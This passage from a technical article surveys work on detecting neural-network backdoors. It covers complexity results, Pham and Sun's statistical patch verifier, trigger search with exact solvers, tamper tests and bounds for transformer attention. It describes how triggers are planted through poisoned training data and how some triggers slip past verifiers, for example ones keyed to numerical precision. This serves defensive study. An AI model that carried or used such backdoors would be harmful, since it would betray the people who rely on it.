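The paper is a single-author preprint dated 25 September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Wurm says he used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to propose formal definitions and draft arguments, and checked every proof himself. The main reduction is about a page long, and a specialist could verify it by hand.

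Completeness describes the worst case. The hard networks in the proof encode logic problems, and a network trained to read digits may be far easier to analyse. Similarly, the satisfiability problem for logical formulas is NP-complete, yet modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with very many variables. Wurm accepts that his problem may have easy instances too. Cryptographers have studied the separate question of whether an attacker can deliberately build a hard one.

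The theorem also requires that trigger length can grow with the network. For phrases of exactly three tokens, the number of candidates is the cube of the vocabulary size, which is polynomial, so an inspector could call a verifier once for each phrase without collapsing the polynomial hierarchy. The theorem explains little of the practical difficulty of detecting short triggers, which comes from the number of phrases and the slowness of each call.

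Another limitation is that Wurm's trigger must work on every input. Deciding exactly whether a trigger reaches a lower success rate, such as 90%, requires counting the inputs on which it works. Wurm notes that nobody has studied the counting versions of his problems, and exact counting is generally at least as hard as answering yes or no. But an inspector who accepts a small margin of error can estimate a phrase's success rate by sampling a few thousand requests. Only the search for the phrase then remains hard, so much of the difficulty that lifts backdoor detection above the first level comes from requiring certainty about every input.

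The theorem treats the weights as fixed, but a buyer might want a verdict that also covers small changes to them, caused for example by memory faults or imprecise hardware. The conditions that describe a network are linear when the weights are known, but contain products of two unknowns when the weights can vary as well. Wurm shows that deciding whether some small change to the weights can lead to an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for networks with no ReLU units, which a verifier can handle in polynomial time when their weights are fixed. Verifiers that rely on linear constraints therefore cannot simply treat the weights as extra variables.

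Wurm assumes that the inspector has the weights, but a black-box inspector needs queries as well as computing time. The two families of models that Hwang and Seok constructed require different numbers of queries, and the gap widens quickly as the families grow. In the easier family, the inspector can learn one binary digit of the hidden model's index from each label, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible models. In the harder one, a query may rule out just one model. With 3,072 possible models, the best strategies need 11 queries for the first family and 1,023 for the second, however fast the inspector's computer is.

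### Transformers and finite arithmetic

Language models are transformers, which combine feedforward layers with attention layers that let each token draw on others. Research on verifying transformers is sparse, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). Existing complexity results mostly concern whether at least one input leads to a given output, which is a simpler question than backdoor detection.

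Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied this question for encoders, which read a whole text and classify it, for example as spam. They proved that the question is undecidable if texts can be of any length and the arithmetic is precise enough, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every encoder.

The proof by Sälzer and colleagues uses tiling puzzles. Each puzzle has a set of tiles and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Solving it means deciding whether some triangular arrangement, of any size, follows the rules and has the required first and last tiles. An arrangement can be written as a text that lists its tiles row by row. For each puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues show how to build a four-layer encoder that works out each tile's row and column, uses attention to find its neighbours, and accepts the text only if every rule holds.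 No algorithm can solve all such puzzles, so no algorithm can decide, for every encoder of this type, whether it accepts any text.

The encoders in the proof use hardmax attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions, while language models use softmax attention, which gives some weight to every position. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a newer proof by Sälzer and others that the question is also undecidable for two-layer softmax transformers without position information or masking. The one-layer case is still open.

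According to *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), idealised transformers that can write out unlimited intermediate steps can carry out any computation. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether such a model will eventually produce a target text, even for a single prompt. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) found that the question is also undecidable in general for state space models, a rival architecture, but decidable under two restrictions common in practice.

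Real models limit the length of their input, which makes the question decidable. For encoders with a maximum text length, Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete when complexity is measured against the length itself. It is NEXPTIME-complete when complexity is measured against the number of digits needed to write the length, so that a limit of 1,000,000 tokens counts as 7. NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The first measure is more natural for a deployed model, since the time needed to read a full context window grows with the window's length.

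Finite precision helps too. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which limits how finely attention can distinguish between positions. If the position signal also repeats at regular intervals, an encoder that accepts a very long text will also accept a shorter version with some stretch deleted. The search can therefore stop at a certain length, but that length may be exponential in the size of the encoder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows an even more extreme case among transformers whose attention picks out a single position. Small models of this type can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, a number with 309 digits when N is 10, and the shortest text they accept can be about that long. A trigger of that length would never fit into a real context window, so the result matters only for models with unlimited input.

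Alsmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feedforward network can reach a given output remains NP-complete under finite precision when the constraints on inputs and outputs are linear. The proof is simpler than the one for real numbers, because an input has finitely many digits and can be checked by running the network on it. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had suggested a higher complexity. Alsmann and colleagues show that the complexity rises only when the specification can refer to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the problem. They also warn that a proof based on exact arithmetic can fail for the rounded arithmetic a chip performs. A verifier should therefore analyse the model in the number format it will run in.

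*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* gives the result closest to today's language models. It covers transformers with causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text. The problem is to decide whether a transformer with two possible outputs avoids one of them on every text in a given set. With finite arithmetic and bounded text length, this is co-NP-complete even for models with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. Avoiding one output means always producing the other, which is what an inspector has to check once the trigger is fixed.

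Backdoor detection for such models is in Σ₂ᴾ when it includes the search for the trigger. The inspector proposes a trigger that should work on every request, and a single request on which the trigger fails refutes the proposal. The same reasoning applies to a full-size language model if its inputs and outputs have length limits and a program can quickly test whether an answer shows the target behaviour. Unlike Wurm's argument, this reasoning does not depend on ReLU units, because anyone can check the refutation by running the model.

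Hardness probably carries over to transformers as well. Attention can gather the bits of a text into one position, and the feedforward layers could then count clauses as Wurm's network does. But his theorem doesn't cover transformers, and a full proof would have to deal with their rounding and normalisation.

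## Proving that a small network has no backdoor

Pham and Sun's verifier for small image classifiers shows how a proof can work despite these hardness results. Wurm considers their task essentially the same as his own Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem, but Pham and Sun make it manageable by accepting a small chance of error, so the verifier doesn't have to cover every possible image.

The inspector chooses the patch's shape and the target label in advance. In the inner step, the verifier tries to prove that no patch forces the target label on every image in a small set. Because the set is fixed, a candidate patch can be checked on each image in turn, and only the search for a patch remains hard. This puts the question in NP instead of one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. The outer step applies a statistical test over many such sets.

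### Ruling out every patch on a few images

Pham and Sun used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its images are 28 by 28 pixels, so a 3 by 3 pixel patch fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions. The verifier takes the positions one at a time, treating the nine patch pixels as unknowns between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and leaving the image's other 775 pixels unchanged.

It then needs to know which outputs the network could produce for any values of those nine pixels. For this it uses abstract interpretation, which runs a network on a whole set of inputs at once by tracking a simplified description of the set. The description comes from DeepPoly, a 2019 method that places each neuron's value between two linear expressions in the neurons of the layer before. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the activation functions need approximating. If the input z of a ReLU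 unit can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, DeepPoly bounds the unit's output from above by a straight line:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The lower bound is either 0 or z. If z is always positive or always negative, the unit is linear over the whole range, so the description is exact.

Each image then has its own set of linear constraints. The patch pixels must stay between 0 and 1, every neuron must stay within its bounds, and the target label must score higher than every other label. The patch is the same on every image, so all the sets share the same nine unknowns. The verifier combines the constraints for all the images and uses a solver to check whether any single patch satisfies them.

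A toy case with one patch pixel p and two images shows how a proof can succeed with a looser description of the network. Suppose that on image A the pixel feeds a ReLU unit h = ReLU(p − 0.5), and the network predicts the target label when h is above 0.35. On image B, it predicts the target label when p is below 0.6. Each image has values of p that work, but image A needs p above 0.85, so no value works on both. DeepPoly's upper bound for the unit is h ≤ p/2. Under this looser description, image A needs only p above 0.7, but that still conflicts with image B, so the solver finds no solution. The proof is valid because the looser description allows everything the real network can do.

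Now suppose image A needs h above only 0.2. In the real network this requires p above 0.7, so there is still no shared trigger. But the looser description requires only p above 0.4, so the solver may return p = 0.5 as a trigger. This trigger is spurious, an artefact of the over-approximation, because in the real network h is 0 at that value and image A keeps its label.

The verifier therefore tests every proposed patch on the network itself. If the patch fails, an optimiser looks for a better one by minimising how far the target label's score falls below the highest score of any other label, summed over the images. Pham and Sun need this search because, as *VeriFlow* (2024) explains, abstract interpretation cannot supply a counterexample when a property fails.

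The inner step returns UNSAFE if it finds a patch that actually works on all the images. It returns SAFE if the solver rules out every position, and UNKNOWN if at least one position is unresolved. Over-approximation can turn a true SAFE into UNKNOWN, but it cannot produce a false SAFE.

The verifier can often rule out a patch position without checking every image, which saves much of the work. If the target label's highest possible score on one image is below some other label's lowest possible score, no patch at that position can make the network output the target label for that image. No patch there can succeed on the whole set either, so the verifier moves to the next position.

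### From a few images to a success rate

A SAFE verdict on five images means only that no patch works on all five. A trigger with a 90% success rate could easily fail on one of them. The outer step accounts for this by measuring how often SAFE occurs.

Suppose a trigger works on a share θ of all images. It then works on all K randomly drawn images with probability θᴷ. When it does, the inner step cannot return SAFE, because a working patch exists and the proof is sound. So the inner step returns SAFE on at most 1 − θᴷ of the random sets. If SAFE clearly occurs more often than that, the network has no trigger with success rate θ.

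For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, θᴷ is 0.5905, so a backdoored network gets SAFE at most 40.95% of the time. To decide whether the true share is higher, Pham and Sun use a sequential probability ratio test, which weighs the evidence after every round and stops as soon as it is strong enough. The user sets a margin δ around the critical share and two error rates, α for wrongly rejecting a safe network and β for wrongly accepting a backdoored one. With all three at 0.01, the test compares a share of p₀ = 0.4195 with one of p₁ = 0.3995. After n rounds, z of them SAFE, it computes

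R = (p₁/p₀)ᶻ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᶻ

and declares the network SAFE once R falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. Each SAFE round multiplies R by 0.3995/0.4195, or about 0.952. After 94 SAFE rounds in a row, R is 0.01014, just above the limit. After 95 it is 0.00965, and the test stops.

Pham and Sun's example, a ReLU network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, took exactly 95 rounds for the target label "0". A round that ends in anything but SAFE multiplies R by about 1.034, which delays the verdict. The label "2" took 188 rounds, which means 133 SAFE results and 55 others. UNKNOWN results therefore lengthen the test but never make a backdoored network look safer. If there are too many, R reaches 99 and the test itself ends in UNKNOWN.

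Whenever the inner step finds a patch that works on all K images, the verifier measures the patch's success rate on the full test set of 10,000 images and returns UNSAFE if the rate reaches θ. An UNSAFE verdict therefore comes with a trigger that anyone can test. The final SAFE verdict has about a 1% risk of error, but this figure applies only to triggers with a success rate of at least 90.3%, because the margin δ leaves a narrow band around the critical share where the test offers no guarantee.

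The test is much slower than it needs to be when the verdicts are this clear, because its small margin makes it distinguish a share of 42% from one of 40%. If the inspector drew only six sets of images and required SAFE on all six, a network with a 90% trigger would pass less than 0.5% of the time (0.4095⁶ ≈ 0.0047). Labels like "2", where only 71% of the verdicts were SAFE, would need a test that tolerates some failures.

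If K is 1, the inner step rarely returns SAFE, because some patch can usually change the label of a single image. A larger K makes SAFE easier to prove but less informative, since even a good trigger will fail on at least one image in a large set. The table shows the effect of K for two ReLU networks, one with three hidden layers of ten neurons and the other with five layers of 50. The times are averages over the ten target labels.

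| Success rate θ | Images per set K | Most SAFE verdicts possible with a backdoor | Unbroken SAFE rounds needed | Time, smaller network | Time, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 41% | 95 | 32 min | 5 h 42 min |
| 90% | 10 | 65% | 150 | 47 min | 8 h 14 min |
| 80% | 5 | 67% | 155 | 56 min | 9 h 12 min |
| 80% | 10 | 89% | 206 | 69 min | 10 h (time limit) |

Ruling out weaker triggers takes longer because a weak trigger fails on most sets of images. SAFE verdicts are therefore common even when the network has such a backdoor, so the test requires more of them to rule one out.

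### What the experiments verified

Pham and Sun first tested the inner step alone on 51 networks trained on clean data. Forty-five had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The other six came from an earlier benchmark and included three convolutional networks and one with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. For each network and target label, the verifier had to prove that no 3 by 3 patch makes the network assign that label to all of the first 100 test images. Pham and Sun excluded images that the network misclassified or already assigned the target label.

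The method succeeded in 455 of 510 tasks (89%), including those for all six benchmark networks. The small networks took from 14 seconds to just under six hours, and the larger ones from about six minutes to four hours. The method was about ten times slower on networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, and failed on them more often, probably because DeepPoly's bounds are looser for tanh.

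These 455 proofs are weak evidence against backdoors. If 80 images remain in the set, a trigger with a 90% success rate would work on all of them only about once in 4,600 times, so SAFE would almost always be the correct verdict even for a network with a serious backdoor. The proofs do show that the solver can complete such proofs on networks of this size.

Results from the full method, which includes the outer step, better show what a buyer could learn. Pham and Sun ran it on six of the small networks with the four settings in the table, for a total of 240 tasks. They limited each task to two hours for three-layer networks and ten hours for five-layer ones. With the best setting, θ = 90% and K = 5, the verifier cleared all ten labels for three networks and nine for a fourth. The largest of these networks has about 50,000 weights. The larger of the two tanh networks reached the ten-hour limit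 in every setting.

In the smaller tanh network, trained on clean data, the verifier found triggers for the labels "2" and "5" that worked on at least 80% of images. Pham and Sun suggest that these may be universal adversarial perturbations, which are changes that nobody planted but that make a network misclassify most inputs.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 poisoned networks, stamping a white 3 by 3 square on one corner of 20% of the training images. The trigger search recovered the exact square in 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average. The other 12 had no usable backdoor, because some gave every image the target label with or without the square, and in the rest the square worked on less than 80% of images. The search therefore found every usable backdoor, but under favourable conditions. Pham and Sun ran it only on images on which the planted square was known to work, so there was always a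 trigger that worked on all of them. An inspector who has never seen the trigger can't select images that way.

DeepPoly's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the widest layer's size, so doubling the width of a network multiplies the time by up to eight. The verifier runs DeepPoly for every image at every patch position. A 3 by 3 patch would have 49,284 positions in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 73 times as many as in an MNIST digit. The positions are independent, so an inspector with many processors could check them in parallel.

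### Triggers the guarantee leaves out

A SAFE verdict covers one trigger shape, one target label and one success rate, for images like those in the sample. An inspector can cover all ten labels by testing each in turn. This doesn't increase the risk of clearing a backdoored network, because such a network would pass only if the test for its own target label went wrong. An inspector who doesn't know the exact trigger shape can choose a square large enough to contain it. The proof remains sound, but the extra free pixels loosen the bounds and make an UNKNOWN verdict more likely.

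Some backdoors work only on certain inputs. Pham and Sun give the example of a face recognition system that identifies Bob as Alice, the manager, when Bob wears the trigger, and treats everyone else normally. Such a trigger has a low success rate over all images, so the standard test could return SAFE. The inspector would have to run the test only on images of Bob. For a digit classifier, this would mean 90 tests, one for each pair of different true and target labels.

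Blended triggers mix a faint pattern into the image instead of replacing pixels. If the inspector knows the mixing ratio, the stamped image is still a linear function of the pattern, and Pham and Sun expect their method to handle such triggers without extra computation.

Input-specific triggers, which change from one image to the next, are a larger gap. One published attack adds a reflection, as if the photograph had been taken through a window. To model it, the inspector would have to know where the reflection falls in each image. Since the reflection can cover the whole image, every pixel would be free to change, and the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything. Also, if the definition of a backdoor let the attacker choose a different patch for each image, ordinary fragility would count as a backdoor. Pham and Sun say that nobody has yet clearly defined what it would mean to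 verify that such backdoors are absent.

Certification methods that guarantee a stable output under small changes to the input have the same limit. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that these methods do not help against semantic backdoors, which are triggered by something the image depicts, or physical backdoors, which are triggered by a real object in the scene.

Rounding can invalidate a proof about exact numbers, and it can also serve as a backdoor trigger. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors built into a convolutional network that respond to the computing environment, such as the numerical precision in use, instead of the input. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would not detect the trigger. These backdoors need very large weights, so inspecting the weights would expose them.

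### Tighter bounds for a shared perturbation

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, extended the approach to larger image classifiers and a different kind of trigger, a pattern added to the whole image that changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε. They use linear functions of the pattern to bound the correct label's lead over each other label. They then solve an integer program (an optimisation problem with some whole-number unknowns) to find the single pattern that leaves the fewest images with a guaranteed correct label.

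The result is a certified accuracy, meaning that no pattern of that size can reduce the network's accuracy on those images below that level. It counts errors of every kind, so it covers all target labels at once. The integer program grows with the number of images and labels but not with the size of the network, so it is practical where an exact description of every neuron would not be.

Zeng and colleagues also extend the result from a sample to all images. The program finds the pattern that does the most certified damage on the sample, so the pattern that is worst for images in general can do no more certified damage on that sample. They therefore need to allow for the sampling error of only one fixed pattern, even though the program searched over infinitely many. At 90% confidence, the allowance is about 11 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. For one MNIST network with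 ε at 6/255 of the brightness range, a sample of 1,000 images gave a certified accuracy of 84.73% over all images, so no pattern of that size can cause errors on more than about 15% of images.

Requiring all images to share one pattern made the bounds tighter. On a small MNIST network with ε = 8/255, the certified accuracy was 63%, compared with 52% when each image could have its own worst pattern. But certified accuracy drops quickly as ε or the network grows. For the largest MNIST network, without special training, it was 45% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the certified accuracy of a residual network trained to resist perturbations fell from 55% at 1/255 to zero at 3/255.

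This is a serious limitation for finding backdoors. Zeng and colleagues planted a faint trigger with a strength of 5/255 in an MNIST network, and its certified accuracy fell sharply before ε reached that level, while a clean copy's did not. But the common white-square trigger changes pixels by the full 255/255. At that strength, certified accuracy was the same for poisoned and clean networks, so it could not be used to tell them apart. Pham and Sun's method has the opposite strengths, since it lets a few pixels take any value but keeps the rest of the image fixed.

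Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, identified a weakness in both methods. They link the images only through the common trigger and compute the bounds for each image separately. Exact reasoning about all the images together would need up to one integer variable for each ReLU unit and each image. With 1,000 units and five images, that is up to 5,000 variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with their number.

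Their verifier, RACoon, instead adjusts the bounds for several images together. The lower bound on a ReLU unit can be any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. Every such line is a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound while it searches for the slopes that best rule out a shared perturbation. In the toy case with images A and B, it would choose the bounds that make their conflict easiest to prove. Banerjee and Singh report that RACoon proves substantially more than the method of Zeng and colleagues on a range of networks. It still returns no answer in some cases where the property holds, and it handles only ReLU networks.

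Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* presents a training method that aims for guarantees against a single perturbation shared across images. This reduces accuracy on ordinary images less than training against a separate perturbation for each image. The method helps a network's developer but not a buyer who receives a finished network.

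None of these methods can handle a network close to the size of a language model. Certificates based on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise and averages the results, are similarly limited. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tests the newest version on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are small image datasets. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, suggests proving properties of separate blocks of a network and combining the results, but calls rigorous proof with large-scale computing a "grand challenge".

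### Searching for triggers with exact solvers

Other researchers use solvers that describe each ReLU unit exactly, so any solution also works on the actual network. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022), by a separate team from Pham and Sun, presents a tool that passes the problem to the existing verifiers Marabou and nnenum. The tool takes one image and one patch position, and uses the verifier to search for pixel values that force the target label. It then tries the patch on the other images in a test set. If the patch fails on more than k of them, the tool excludes those exact pixel values and searches again.

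A trigger that fails on at most k images must work on at least one of any k + 1 images. So if the solver proves, for each of k + 1 images, that no patch forces any target label, the network has no such trigger.

Many images have a patch that works only on that image, and VPN then has to exclude failed patches one by one. A 3 by 3 patch with 256 shades per pixel has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible settings. VPN therefore stops after a time limit and treats the image as if no trigger existed, so a clean verdict that depends on a time-out is not a proof.

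The experiments tested VPN's ability to find triggers. Sun and colleagues set k so high that the tool stopped at the first patch that worked on a single image. On two poisoned digit classifiers with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, the patches they report worked on about 95% to 97% of images, presumably because the planted backdoor had created a shortcut to the target label.

To test networks too large for the solver, Sun and colleagues trained a small network on the same poisoned data as the large one, found a trigger in the small network and tried it on the large one. Triggers from the small digit classifiers worked on 40% to 81% of images when tried on two convolutional networks, the larger of which had about 746,000 parameters. For traffic signs, the solver took 85 minutes to find a patch that worked on just over 30% of images in a network with about 140,000 parameters. The same patch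 worked on 60% of images in a network more than three times as large.

Few buyers have the training data. Sun and colleagues say that transfer does not strictly require it, but they used it in their experiments. A proof that the small network is clean does not by itself prove that the large one is. VPN also found a trigger in a clean digit classifier, with a success rate of 57%. Unlike the triggers from poisoned networks, those from clean ones did not transfer to the convolutional networks. That difference might help distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones, but the evidence comes from very few networks.

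### Detecting a tampered copy

A company that trained its own network and uploaded it to a cloud service faces an easier problem, because it has a trusted original. It wants to know whether the service is running an altered copy, which it can query but not inspect. Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, used the general-purpose constraint solver Z3 to design a test input for which the original and the altered copy would give noticeably different answers.

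To find a test input, Docena and colleagues describe one typical attack, which increases 30% of the weights leading to the output and leaves the others unchanged or lowers them slightly. The solver then looks for an ordinary-looking image whose score would shift by a set amount under those changes. Ideally, the test input would expose every possible alteration, but searching for one would bring back a second quantifier, since the same input would have to work for all altered networks, and the problem would take too much computation to solve.

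They tested this on a network that distinguishes speed-limit signs from stop signs in greyscale images of 14 by 14 pixels. It has 60 ReLU units and about 6,750 parameters. The solver found a suitable image in 71 seconds. Tampering with the network changed the output probability for that image by 7.4 percentage points. Harmless differences in numerical precision changed it by less than a thousandth of a point, far below the alarm threshold of one point.

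The solver ran out of resources on four of the six network sizes tested, again because the ReLU units have so many on-off combinations. Docena and colleagues improved on this by fixing each unit in its usual state on the training data. If the solver finds no solution, their algorithm frees the units one at a time, starting with the least predictable, and tries again after each. Any solution it finds is also a solution to the original problem, and once every unit is free, the search covers every combination. With this method, the solver handled networks with up to 120 ReLU units but failed at 180.

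A large difference in the answer is strong evidence of tampering, but a matching answer does not guarantee that the copy is intact, because the attacker may have changed other weights. The test also detects only changes made after the company saved its original. If the training data was poisoned, the original and the copy contain the same backdoor and give the same answers.

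## Extending proofs to transformers

Verifiers for small image classifiers only have to approximate the activation functions, because the weights are fixed. Transformers are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An attacker who changes one token can therefore change both factors.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. When the model processes a token with query q, the head gives each token j that it attends to a score sⱼ, which is large when q and the key kⱼ match. To get the score, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

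aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ)

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where the weights aⱼ are computed from query-key products by a softmax. A verifier therefore has to bound the query-key products, the softmax, and the products of weights and values.

### How the bounds loosen

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens, and every query, key and value is a single number. The attacker controls the first token, whose query q and key k₁ can each lie between 1.9 and 2.1. The second token's key is fixed at 1, and both tokens have the value 2. The head outputs a weighted average of the two values, which is always 2, so the attacker can't change the output.

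Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. The first score, q × k₁, lies between 3.61 and 4.41, and the second, q × 1, between 1.9 and 2.1. A token's weight is smallest when its own score is lowest and the other score is highest. So the first token's weight is at least 1/(1 + exp(2.1 − 3.61)) = 0.819 and, by the same reasoning, at most 0.925. The second token's weight lies between 0.075 and 0.181. Multiplying each weight by 2 and adding the results gives an output between 1.79 and 2.21.

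The table shows what happens if this output becomes both q and k₁ in the next layer, and everything else stays the same.

| Layer | Range for q and k₁ | Range for the first token's weight | Range for the output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 to 2.10 | 0.819 to 0.925 | 1.79 to 2.21 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.79 to 2.21 | 0.728 to 0.957 | 1.54 to 2.46 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.54 to 2.46 | 0.481 to 0.989 | 0.98 to 3.02 | 2 |

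The uncertainty roughly doubles in each layer, although none of it is real after the first layer. Interval arithmetic ignores two relationships between the values. The weights add up to 1, so they can't both be high at the same time. Both scores also contain the same q, so their difference in the first layer is q × (k₁ − 1), which lies between 1.71 and 2.31. Interval arithmetic allows anything from 1.51 to 2.51. Better verifiers for transformers keep track of some of these relationships.

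### Certificates for small classifiers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verification algorithm for transformers with attention. It carries linear bounds through the network, much as DeepPoly does, and adds new ones for products. If x lies between x_L and x_U, and y between y_L and y_U, then

xy ≤ y_U·x + x_L·y − x_L·y_U

because (x − x_L)(y_U − y) is never negative. The right-hand side is a plane that touches the true product along two edges of the region and is loosest at the opposite corner. The algorithm uses such bounds to check that the correct label's score stays above every other label's. If it does, no change within the region can alter the model's answer.

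Researchers mostly applied this to sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a review is positive or negative. Bonaert and colleagues (2021) used abstract interpretation for the same task. They improved speed and precision partly by requiring the softmax weights to add up to 1, according to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). In the example above, that constraint alone would give the exact output. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derived tighter bounds for the softmax itself, which certified more images for three attention-based digit classifiers.

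Recent work has improved the bounds for products too. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, add a second plane, which is tight where the 2020 plane is loose. The lower of the two planes would be the better bound everywhere, but it has a fold in the middle, and passing folded bounds through many layers takes exponential time. They therefore write the lower plane as P₁ − ReLU(P₁ − P₂) and replace the ReLU with a straight line of slope α. The result is a single plane,

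(1 − α)·P₁ + α·P₂

which is a valid bound for any α between 0 and 1. An optimiser then adjusts the slopes throughout the network until the proof succeeds or time runs out. RACoon uses the same freedom for ReLU units.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They looked for the largest distance ε by which they could move one word's vector and still prove that the label stays the same. This certified distance was close to the 2020 algorithm's for one-layer models and up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models, because better bounds in each layer leave less error to compound. They compared their method only with the 2020 algorithm, not with other recent ones.

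Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve the softmax step exactly when each token has a fixed value and a score known only to lie within a range. To find the lowest possible weighted average, they sort the tokens by value. The minimum always occurs when the lowest-valued tokens have their highest possible scores and all other tokens have their lowest. For 49 tokens, this leaves 50 cases to check, one for each place to divide the sorted list. They also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the same information.

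The tests used small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. A certificate proves that changing each pixel's brightness by up to ε cannot alter the label. For a model with 49 tokens that distinguishes zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 46.5% to 92.5% at ε = 0.03. For a 16-token model that recognises all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In selected small tests, the method took less than 0.1 seconds per case, while a branch-and-bound search, which repeatedly splits the input region, took more than four minutes.

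### From small changes to new tokens

Certificates for small changes provide little evidence about backdoors, because a trigger adds or replaces whole tokens. Swapping one token vector for another of the same length at right angles to it is a change of about 140% of that length. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows how far current bounds are from covering such a change. The study examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 text-generating model with about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

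Each test covered a single head. Every token vector the head reads could move by a set percentage of its length, and the verifier had to bound the head's output in a chosen direction. One verifier, CROWN, is a widely used tool that carries linear bounds through a network. With five tokens and movements of 0.1%, CROWN's bound typically exceeded the highest output found by 8% of the output's actual range. With movements of 1%, the excess was 217% of that range, which made the bound nearly useless.

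Ataei's new method describes scores, weights and values in one optimisation problem. It reduced the excess to about 1% and 10% respectively, but it is much slower than CROWN. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per head, while the new method took about 22 seconds with five tokens and more than six minutes with thirteen. At that rate, analysing all 144 heads on a thirteen-token text would take about 15 hours and produce 144 separate bounds instead of a proof about the model.

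Depth adds a further problem. When a token vector moves slightly, a layer's output changes mostly in proportion, with a small curved remainder. CROWN bounds each operation's contribution to this remainder separately and adds up the worst cases, even though no single movement could cause them all. Ataei calculated that this should inflate the bound by a median factor of 140 across 132 combinations of a GPT-2 layer, a head in the next layer and a size of movement. For the smaller movements, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than calculated.

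Lists of tokens are easier to handle than regions of vectors, at least for a single head. Let hⱼ be the value of token j in the direction of interest. The head's output can exceed some number λ exactly when some choice of tokens gives

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)·(hⱼ − λ) > 0

If the attending token is fixed, each term depends on only one other token, so the verifier can choose the best token for each position separately. For a three-token trigger placed before a fixed request, the verifier scores 50,000 candidates for each of the three positions instead of trying every combination, and repeats the comparison for a few dozen values of λ. This gives the exact worst case. If the attending token can vary too, the verifier repeats the calculation for each of its possible values.

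This shortcut applies directly only in the first layer, where each token's vector depends just on the token and its position. In later layers, each vector also depends on earlier tokens, so the choices are no longer independent. Different heads may also reach their worst cases with different triggers, so a verifier that combined those worst cases would overestimate again.

### Shorter proofs from an explanation of the model

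The verifiers above use little information about a model beyond its architecture and weights. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm those weights implement, can provide more. If researchers know how a model reaches its answers, they may be able to prove something about it without checking every case.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no feedforward layers and 8,320 weights. The researchers found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to.

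They turned this explanation into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. A separate mathematical argument shows that the calculation is valid for any weights. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guaranteed accuracy falls, but the guarantee still holds. They measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over models) |
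|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify two parts of the model | 2 million | 28.3% |

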